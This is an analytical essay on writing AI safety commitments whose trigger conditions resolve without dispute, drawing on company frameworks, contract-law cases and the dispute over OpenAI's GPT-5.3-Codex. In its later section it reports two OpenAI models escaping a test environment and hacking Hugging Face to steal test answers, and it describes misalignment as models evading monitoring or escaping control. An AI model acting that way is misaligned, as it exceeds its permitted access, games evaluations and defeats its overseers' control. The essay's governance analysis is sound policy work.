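# Writing if-then AI safety commitments whose trigger conditions can be resolved without dispute

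## What an if-then safety commitment is and when it counts as settled

An if-then safety commitment is a promise, usually from a company that develops advanced AI, to take a stated precaution if one of its models reaches a stated level of ability. Companies publish these promises in policies or safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs more time to prepare them.

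In his main example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. In the fuller version, the developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy and use to run it) so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even store it.

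If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect such a model next year can sign because they expect the precautions to follow soon, and those who expect it in fifty years, or never, can sign because they expect to pay for some testing and little else. Karnofsky rightly presents this as a compromise between the camps, but it works by postponing their argument. The signatories have agreed on what follows from X but not on how to recognise it. When a powerful model finishes training, one camp will have strong reasons to find X and the other will have strong reasons not to.

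### The form in three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, pairs each capability threshold with the company's own plans and, separately, with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. If models can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. Its firm promises to delay development are in an appendix and depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, which the company explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open new routes and also needs safeguards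 during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promises a broader approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, at version 3.1 since April 2026, sets Critical Capability Levels for the gravest risks. It now also has lower Tracked Capability Levels, which, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

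### Five parts, and the quarrel each one prevents

In a hypothetical commitment about hacking, an outside institute keeps a list of twenty widely used programs. Before a developer releases a model, the institute gives the model fifty attempts to break into each program, with a standard set of tools and no human help after the first instruction. The commitment is triggered if the model breaks into three or more programs and the institute reports this within thirty days of receiving the model. The developer then withholds the model from the public until the institute's staff have spent two hundred hours trying to get a working attack past the model's safeguards and failed.

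That paragraph has five parts: a state of affairs (the model can break into at least three of the programs unaided), the evidence that counts (fifty attempts each, with those tools), a resolver (the institute, which alone makes the finding), a date, and a consequence. The consequence is the "then", and the other four parts make up the trigger condition. A drafter still has to write all five together, because people read a condition more or less strictly depending on its consequence.

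If the commitment leaves out the state of affairs and the institute only has to find the model "dangerous at hacking", the two sides will disagree about what the promise covers. For example, the developer had attacks on banks and power grids in mind, but a critic points to a flaw that the model found in a chat program.

Without a rule on what evidence counts, two honest testers can get opposite answers. A model may fail when the developer gives it one try per program, but succeed when an outsider gives it fifty tries and a debugger. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and Karnofsky warned that a model which seems to lack a capability may show it after different prompting, further training or added tools. Real frameworks tend to leave the rule on evidence open. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations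 will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Suppose everyone has the same logs but disagrees about whether one of the three successful runs involved human help, because an engineer restarted a crashed server during it. Without a resolver, nobody has the authority to settle this, and in practice the developer, who holds the model, acts on its own interpretation.

The date in a condition matters because better tools can later make the same model more capable. Suppose the model hacks into two programs in March and the developer releases it in April. In September, somebody writes better tools, and the same model hacks into five. Critics will argue that the condition was true all along, and the developer will argue that it was false on the day that mattered. Also, nobody can ever record an undated condition as unmet, since it may come true tomorrow.

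If a commitment doesn't specify the consequence, the parties can agree that the model met the trigger condition but disagree about whether the developer must add a filter or halt. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework left room for this kind of dispute. As Karnofsky noted in 2024, it listed possible mitigations without matching them to capability levels, and left the company to choose case by case.

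*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, roughly shows which parts companies write down. In an edition that covered twelve companies, all twelve policies addressed accountability, nine addressed how often to evaluate, eight addressed conditions for halting development, and seven addressed elicitation. METR's headings do not match the five parts exactly. A policy can also mention elicitation without specifying how much is enough, so the figures probably overstate how complete the policies are.

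### Ambiguity, vagueness, gaps and inconclusive evidence

A condition can have all its parts and still fail to settle, for reasons that call for different repairs.

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Before deployment" can mean before the public gets a model or before the developer's own staff do, and the two may be months apart. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity in the scope of its risk reports by writing "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed". In 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed over how to read a passage of the Preparedness Framework as it applied to the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

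Wording is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's threshold for Critical hacking ability, which covers, among other things, a model that can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to a program's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The meaning of "many" is clear, but it doesn't settle whether nine systems would be enough. Drafters can reduce vagueness but not remove it. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to work that would otherwise require one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain the small number as "E.g., hundreds" and "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These notes rule out many readings, but because they only give examples, the exact boundary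 could still be disputed.

A gap is a situation that the drafters did not foresee and the wording does not cover. Suppose a threshold concerns what "a model" can do, and the developer runs three models as a team that can do what none of them can do alone. The wording is clear about single models but does not address teams.

Inconclusive evidence is a different problem, in which the condition is clear but the available tests cannot establish whether it is true. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary test results and expert assessments for Astra, then an unreleased model, and concluded only that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. The vagueness of "many" may have made that judgment harder, but replacing the word with a number would not have completed the testing. Anthropic (2026) had the same difficulty with its own thresholds. It called them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected,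 but the problem it described was mostly inconclusive evidence.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick check for unclear questions. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who helped found the field, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every past and future fact, including the result of any possible measurement, but who makes no judgments. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later held the questions in his forecasting studies to the same standard, because nobody can score a forecast fairly if the question has to be reinterpreted once the outcome is known.

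If a condition is vague, ambiguous or has a gap, the clairvoyant has to ask the drafter what it means. If the hacking commitment said "many of the programs" instead of "three or more", she would know that the model will break into exactly six, but not whether six counts as many. If a condition applies "before deployment", she has to ask which deployment is meant. If the developer is going to release a team of three models, she can foresee the release but has to ask whether a team counts as a model.

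A condition can pass the clairvoyance test and still leave everyone who has to apply it arguing, because the clairvoyance test does not check whether the available evidence will settle the question. Suppose the condition is that the model could break into three of the twenty programs if skilled testers had a year to get the best out of it. The clairvoyant can say yes or no at once, because she knows the result of a test that nobody has run. The developer and its critics do not know the result, and they cannot run a year-long test before a release on Friday.

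The test also catches fewer gaps in practice than it seems to on paper, because the drafter has to play the clairvoyant and cannot ask about a situation she hasn't thought of. It helps to give the text to someone with a motive to escape the commitment.

A commitment can avoid the problem of inconclusive evidence by making its condition about the evidence itself. The trigger in the invented commitment is what the model does in the institute's fifty attempts, rather than what it could do under ideal conditions, so the institute and the clairvoyant would both judge it by the same number. However, that number may be a poor guide to the danger.

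### Why agreement matters

A trigger needs precise wording because outsiders can hold a company to its commitment only if they can tell when it applies. Loose wording lets a company defend any release, and it also leaves a company that kept its promise unable to show that it did.

Competitors rely on the answer too. One of the competitor clauses in Anthropic's appendix applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay development until it can. To apply the clause, Anthropic must judge its competitors' safety arguments. It concedes in the same document that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

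California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess capability thresholds, and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A disputed sentence in a framework can therefore now lead to an enforcement action, whereas under a purely voluntary framework the main consequence was some damage to the company's reputation.

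However, the duty does not necessarily apply to the best-known documents. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and notes that its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than any statutory one. A loose phrase in either company's main policy is therefore not automatically a legal problem, but the same wording can also appear in a legal document. The top tier for cyber offence in OpenAI's legal document repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, including "many" and "hardened".

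In the same document, OpenAI describes a finding on a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This may protect the company better than exact wording would. To prove a breach, an attorney general would have to show that OpenAI judged badly, which is much harder than showing that a score was above a threshold. How much a court would demand of such a judgment is an open question.

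### Settled without dispute, and settled correctly

People can agree on whether a condition has been met even when the result misjudges the danger. Suppose the institute's twenty programs, along with known attacks on them, leak into a model's training data. The model reproduces the attacks from memory and breaks into eight of the programs. Everyone accepts the result and the developer holds the model back, though it could not have attacked anything else. Another model breaks into none of the twenty but is very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. Everyone accepts that result too, and the developer releases the model.

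Memorisation is a known problem in real testing, and Karnofsky mentions that test designers try to keep their tasks off the public web. He also points out that most practical tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails one is probably far from the threshold, while a model that passes may or may not be near it. OpenAI similarly says that some of its evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that a pass does not establish that the model has it. An exact trigger tied to such a test could be resolved without dispute but would fire too early.

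Anthropic wrote that it stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too conservative relative to the real threshold of concern. This is a fair objection to bad tests but a weaker one to exact conditions in general, because even a condition that tracks the danger closely gives little protection if the developer can release the model while people argue about whether the condition has been met.

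## Wording that allows two readings

Ambiguous wording usually survives drafting because nobody notices it. Each side reads the sentence in its own way and signs. They discover the other reading later, when money or a product launch depends on which one is right, and by then each side has a reason to prefer one of them. Judges have dealt with such sentences for centuries, and a few well-known cases show how easily the drafters could have prevented the dispute.

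### Ships, chickens and a comma

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, a merchant named Raffles agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless left Bombay that season, one in October and one in December. Raffles sent his cotton on the December ship, and when it reached Liverpool the buyers refused to take it, saying they had meant the October ship. The court found for the buyers and gave no reasons. Lawyers have since read the case to mean that if a term fits two things equally well, and each side reasonably had a different one in mind, there is no contract. Stating the month of sailing in the contract would have prevented the dispute.

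A model's name can create the same problem. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises, asked Google about new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also run further ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side, suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model. Outsiders cannot check either account, because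 "Deep Think" names a product rather than one set of weights. A commitment can avoid this by identifying the model with a version number or a hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes whenever they do.

In 1960, a federal court in New York decided *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.*, a dispute over the meaning of the word "chicken". A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York seller, and for the heavier size the seller shipped stewing chickens, which are older and tougher. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

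One witness, who bought for a Swiss chain, testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own contracts he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. A witness for the seller said that chicken was everything except a goose, a duck and a turkey. The government's inspection rules, to which the contract indirectly referred, counted stewing chickens as chickens. The price also supported the seller's reading, because young birds of the heavier size cost more on the market than the buyer had agreed to pay. Writing "broilers and fryers only" in the contract would have prevented the lawsuit, but without those words the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning. Judge Henry Friendly found that it had not done so and dismissed the claim.

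Frontier policies use the word "model" loosely. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, and said that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI could have prevented this ambiguity by writing "general-purpose model" if it meant to exempt coding models, or "any model, whatever its purpose" if it didn't.

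*O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) concerned a Maine statute that exempts some food workers from overtime pay. Its list of exempt work read "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution". The dairy's delivery drivers distributed food but did not pack it. They were owed overtime if "packing for shipment or distribution" was one activity, but not if "packing for shipment" and "distribution" were separate items.

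Both sides had reasonable arguments. The dairy pointed out that a list normally has an "or" before its last item, so "distribution" had to be that item, and that legislators following Maine's drafting manual would have left out the comma that would have made this obvious. The drivers pointed out that every other activity on the list ended in "-ing", so "distribution" belonged with "shipment". The appeals court could not decide from the text alone, so it applied a Maine rule that courts should read wage laws generously towards the workers they protect, and ruled for the drivers. The dairy settled for $5 million in 2018. By then the legislature had replaced the commas with semicolons and "distribution" with "distributing", either of which would have removed the ambiguity.

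### How courts choose between readings

A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, but that often doesn't settle the dispute. Friendly found both meanings of "chicken" in the dictionary. The court then looks at the surrounding text, assuming that the drafter used words consistently and included none without a purpose. The dairy relied on the second assumption when it argued that shipment and distribution were so alike that nobody would list both as purposes of packing.

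If the text does not settle the matter, a court may turn to outside evidence, such as letters, drafts and what the parties told each other. New York courts traditionally require an ambiguity in the document before they admit this evidence, while California courts consider it provisionally to decide whether the words could have the proposed meaning. The Peerless contract shows why the stricter approach can mislead, because a judge could not have learned from the text alone that there were two ships of that name.

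Trade usage is what people in a line of business normally mean by a term, and it binds newcomers less easily. The seller in *Frigaliment* was new to poultry, so the buyer had to show either that the seller knew the usage or that it was so widespread that anyone would have known it. Courts in the United States also give weight to later conduct, meaning how the parties carried out the agreement before the dispute, but English courts generally refuse to consider it.

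The last rule is to read ambiguous words against the party that wrote them. Lawyers call this *contra proferentem*, and it holds the drafter responsible for an ambiguity that only the drafter could have prevented. It matters most for documents such as insurance policies, which one side writes and the other can only accept. Under California's civil code, it applies only when the other rules have not removed the uncertainty.

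All of this rests on the principle that a court asks what a reasonable reader would have understood, so a meaning that one side kept to itself counts for little. The tools often conflict, and then the result depends on which side loses a tie. In *Frigaliment* the buyer lost because it had the burden of proof, and in *Oakhurst* the dairy lost because of the rule protecting workers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

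OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes it as the first launch OpenAI has treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, and the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

The framework lists its rules for each level in a table with columns for capability, risk and safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI called for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when it uses such a model internally on a large scale, and referred to Appendix C.2 for examples. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or escaping from the company's computers. A sentence in the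 risk column begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and describes a model that gets around OpenAI's monitoring and so undermines the company's control over every other risk. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written. High cyber capability triggers the safeguards, and OpenAI had declared the model High but did not appear to have the safeguards in place. On the group's reading, this also breached SB 53, California's law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI read the phrase about autonomy in the risk column as a condition on the safeguards next to it. On that reading, the company was not required to have safeguards against misalignment, because it thought the model lacked long-range autonomy.

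OpenAI had given this reading in a note near the end of the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. Its "intended meaning" was that a High cyber model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, and future versions of the framework would make this more explicit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the company's reply to the Midas Project. A spokesperson was "confident in our compliance" and said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this result.

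Whether OpenAI had complied depended almost entirely on which reading was used, because it had little room to argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for the report the framework requires on internal deployment risks.

The company's finding on autonomy was also weaker than the spokesperson implied. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench. But it also described the model's performance in simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre had observed the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for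 completing tasks autonomously. None of this proves that the model could run a whole cyberattack unaided, but "no evidence" understates what had been found.

Several outsiders denied that there was any ambiguity, but they were probably too confident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in a post on X, which Nolan quoted, that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, appeared when the framework was new, ten months before the disputed release. It listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably", and a footnote explained that long-range autonomy might also be needed to trigger them and that the result was "confusing".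 The post's author plainly distrusted OpenAI and had no motive to make excuses for it.

### What happened afterwards

California has taken no publicly known enforcement action over the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office might conclude that the clause is not a legal matter, because OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the separate Frontier Governance Framework. That document's table of cyber tiers repeats most of the High threshold but omits the line about misalignment safeguards. The document is undated, so it is unclear whether it was already OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. In August, OpenAI asked the state to go further and require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity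 incidents*).

There is no public sign yet of the promised rewording of the disputed clause. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still applying the version it had published in April 2025. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to codify its safety practices in training.

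Meanwhile, the dispute had shifted from what the clause meant to what had happened. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, reportedly operating on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. On that evidence, the condition would be met under either reading.

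The break-in also exposed another ambiguity in OpenAI's threshold for Critical, which covers zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". The phrase could mean exploits at every level up to the most severe, or exploits of any severity. Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he told Nolan that OpenAI might require a more severe flaw than the ones the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. When OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical in September, it summarized the threshold in plainer words and omitted "of all severity levels".

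### Which reading the courts' tools favour

The ordinary meaning of the text supports the Midas Project's reading. The instruction in the safeguards column applies to High cyber capability and contains no reference to autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument comes from the surrounding text, which people who call the clause unambiguous tend to overlook. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere the framework requires High models to have safeguards that minimise "the associated risk". If that risk arises only with long-range autonomy, then a model without long-range autonomy has no associated risk to guard against.

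But other parts of the text, such as the limits on other safeguards, count against OpenAI, and I think more heavily when taken together.

When OpenAI restricted a safeguard, it put the restriction in the same line, as in "for external deployment" or "for large-scale internal deployment". It could have added autonomy in the same way but did not. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, whose "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that is High in any category. If the cyber row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to what this entry covers.

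The appendix that the clause cites is even stronger evidence against the narrower reading. It lists the claims a developer can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which tests of long-range autonomy are supposed to establish. But if OpenAI's requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, a developer could never use that claim for a model subject to it. On balance, the surrounding text favours the Midas Project's reading, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

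The appendix also shows that the two readings are closer than the public argument suggested. Autonomy matters under both, but they differ over who has the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must either show that a High cyber model lacks autonomy or put other safeguards in place. On OpenAI's reading, it has to do neither until there is evidence that the model has autonomy. Nobody had a robust test for autonomy, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, as the buyer did in *Frigaliment*.

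There is little outside evidence for either reading. OpenAI's drafts from early 2025 might show what its staff meant, but they are not public. The LessWrong post shows that an independent reader saw both readings and thought the Midas Project's was more likely, which slightly supports it. Trade usage supports neither, because "High" and "long-range autonomy" are OpenAI's own terms, and the few companies that write such policies each use their own vocabulary.

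Later conduct appears to favour OpenAI. In the safety reports for its next models, *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5*, the company again relied on having no evidence of long-range autonomy, citing TerminalBench and the models' limited ability to stay on a goal during internal use. But both reports came out after the dispute had started, when OpenAI had a strong reason to be consistent. There was no earlier conduct to examine, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in this category.

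The rule that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter clearly favours the Midas Project, because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and nobody outside could negotiate its wording. In a contract case, OpenAI's admission of ambiguity would be risky, because the rule applies only to ambiguous text. Taken together, the tools of interpretation give the Midas Project the better case, but a less certain one than some critics described.

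### A clarification published with the product it excuses

OpenAI deserves some credit for its note. It disclosed the problem itself, in a document its critics were sure to read. The phrase about autonomy had been in the framework since April 2025, so the company did not invent its reading for this case. A company may also know better than anyone else what it meant to promise.

But if others were relying on what OpenAI wrote, the commitment should be judged by its wording rather than by what OpenAI meant. They had no access to the intended meaning until the day of the release, and the note narrowed OpenAI's duty just as that duty would have become burdensome. The clause also concerns internal use. OpenAI cited its monitoring of internal use as evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, so staff must have been using the model before the note appeared. If that use was large-scale, the duty had already arisen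 under the Midas Project's reading, and the clarification came after the supposed breach. Johnston's group argued that OpenAI should have cleared up the wording before it released the model.

A fair rule would apply such a clarification to later models but give it little weight for the model it accompanies. Readers can immediately accept a clarification that widens the drafter's own duty, because a company has no obvious reason to invent one. OpenAI might have lost little by following this rule in February. It could have kept its interpretation for later models and applied the stricter reading to GPT-5.3-Codex, or said openly that it was making an exception.

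The rules above come mostly from contract law, which protects people who made a bargain. The public made no bargain with OpenAI, so the rules don't bind a court or anyone else reading a voluntary policy. Even if the clause came before a judge under SB 53, the judge might read the ambiguity against OpenAI as the drafter, or might give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, as courts sometimes do when a penalty is at stake. For a voluntary policy, the rules are useful mainly as a check on the reader, who has to look at the appendix and the column headings before calling the text plain.

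### Repairing the clause

Like the Maine statute, the disputed clause contains a phrase whose scope is unclear. Putting every condition in the same sentence as the duty, and using the risk column only for explanation, would fix this. If OpenAI had wanted the stricter rule, it could have written, "Before large-scale internal deployment of any model at High in cybersecurity, with or without long-range autonomy, the safeguards in Appendix C.2 must be in place." For the looser rule, it could have written "any model that is at High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy".

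The looser version removes the ambiguity but would not have ended the dispute, because the parties also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. To settle that, the sentence would also need a specific test for autonomy and a rule for whether a model counts as autonomous until it fails the test or only once it passes.

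## General standards and exact rules

A drafter who has removed every double meaning from a condition still has to decide how much of it to settle in advance. Many merger contracts let the buyer withdraw if the seller's business suffers a "material adverse effect". This is a standard, which describes the kind of event that matters and leaves someone to judge later whether a particular event is bad enough. A catastrophe bond that pays out when a hurricane's central pressure falls below a stated number of millibars contains a rule, because there is nothing left to judge once the pressure has been measured. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is a standard, while the invented hacking commitment is a rule because it specifies three programs out of twenty.

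### When each is cheaper

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known account of the choice between rules and standards, treats it as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers can do so before people act, by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a judge can do so afterwards, by deciding whether a driver's speed was "excessive".

He assumes that a rule costs more to write, because the drafter has to study the problem before any case arises, and that a standard costs more to use, because every driver, lawyer and judge who needs an answer has to study the problem again. A rule is therefore cheaper if the same question comes up often, but not if it comes up rarely or never. Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to write and $20,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $200,000 to apply each time. The rule costs $450,000 more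 to write but saves $180,000 at each use, so it is cheaper overall from the third use on.

Kaplow adds that people can follow a law only if they can find out what it requires. A rule is easier to look up, so more people know it when they act. He also argues that the crudeness people usually complain about in rules comes from simplicity, not from deciding in advance, because a drafter can include as many exceptions as they want.

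Capability thresholds are applied often, which seems to favor exact rules. A developer has to apply its thresholds to each major model, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's releases were only about six weeks apart, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of one of the company's safety reports. But an exact rule saves work only if it stays good for many uses. If researchers learn every few months that last year's test measured the wrong thing, the developer has to keep rewriting the rule.

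In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), contract law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis made the case for leaving terms vague. They divide the cost of a contract into the front-end cost of negotiating and drafting and the back-end cost of possible litigation. When drafting, the parties have to provide for many possible futures, most of which never happen. A court has to deal only with the one that did, and it has the benefit of hindsight. Most contracts also never reach a court, so the parties should discount the cost of a trial by the small chance of having one. If the future is hard to predict and the court is competent, two well-advised companies may sensibly write "material" and let a judge decide later what counts as material. They can still guide the judge, for example by saying who has to prove what.

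This argument partly fits AI, because few futures are harder to draft for. But Scott and Triantis assume that a neutral court will settle disputes over the terms, and a voluntary safety framework usually has none. A developer that writes "significantly" into its own policy decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

### What "material" meant in Akorn

*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) shows how much work it can take to resolve a general standard once a dispute begins, even with a good court. In April 2017 Fresenius Kabi, a German healthcare company, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Fresenius could withdraw if Akorn suffered a material adverse effect. The contract gave no figure for this and defined it circularly, as anything that had "a material adverse effect" on the business, with exceptions such as industry-wide downturns.

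Akorn's business collapsed within months. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55% in 2017. Fresenius withdrew from the deal in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery followed earlier cases in asking whether the decline would matter to a buyer who meant to own the company for years. Fresenius had to prove that it would. Because the size of the decline was not enough by itself, Laster also relied on its length, a full year with no sign of recovery, and on its causes. Akorn's best-selling products faced new competitors, which was a problem for Akorn more than for its industry, so the exception for general downturns did not help it. He found a second material effect in Akorn's unreliable laboratory data, which he estimated would reduce the company's value by about $900 million,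 or 21%. He warned readers not to treat that percentage as a threshold for other cases.

The court reached these findings after a five-day trial with 16 live witnesses, 54 depositions and nearly 1,900 exhibits, and Laster's opinion ran to 246 pages. The court hurried, and ruled a little over five months after Akorn sued. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 2018. No Delaware court had previously let a buyer out of a merger on this ground.

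If the contract had defined a 40% fall in yearly earnings as material, an accountant could have settled the first finding. But that rule would not have covered the laboratory data. Scott and Triantis had this kind of problem in mind when they defended vague terms.

The five-month delay in *Akorn* did limited damage because the sale could not go ahead while the parties argued. But a developer can usually release a model while a dispute over a safety threshold continues. Five months is also longer than the gap between one model and the next.

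### Words of degree in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written safety commitments of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, gave a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

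Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them by any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. They concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores are matters of judgment. The scores measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or whether the company follows it. A low score may also reflect missing knowledge more than evasion. Even the composite of best practices scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, against 75% on governance. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods of analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed.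 In Kaplow's terms, a rule is costly to write when the research it depends on has not been done.

Putting a number in a threshold does not necessarily make it a rule. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended stating thresholds as absolute risk, for example a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The figure is exact, but nobody can measure such a chance. Two experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred, and the parties would then argue over those estimates instead of the threshold's wording.

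Anthropic took a different approach in May 2026, when it rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold, in version 3.1, applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", obtain and use weapons with the potential to do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording is more specific about the help required. The model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

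Anthropic uses examples in footnotes to narrow the remaining words of degree. Besides the notes on "otherwise" and "a small number", it describes a well-resourced team as, for example, one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, so nobody can argue that the threshold concerns only governments with unlimited budgets. The harm must now be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

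The wording still does not specify how good a substitute the model has to be. It might have to match the specialist, or only give the team a fair chance of success. "Comparable" could refer to deaths, economic cost or both. The wording also introduces a new gap by treating scarce expertise as the main barrier, so a model that removed some other obstacle would not meet the threshold, however much it helped. The neighbouring threshold for weapons that are not novel still uses "significantly help", without a footnote. In 2024, Anthropic explained a similar phrase by comparing what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It also kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The company can apply such a list internally, but can't use it to settle a dispute with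 anyone who has not seen it.

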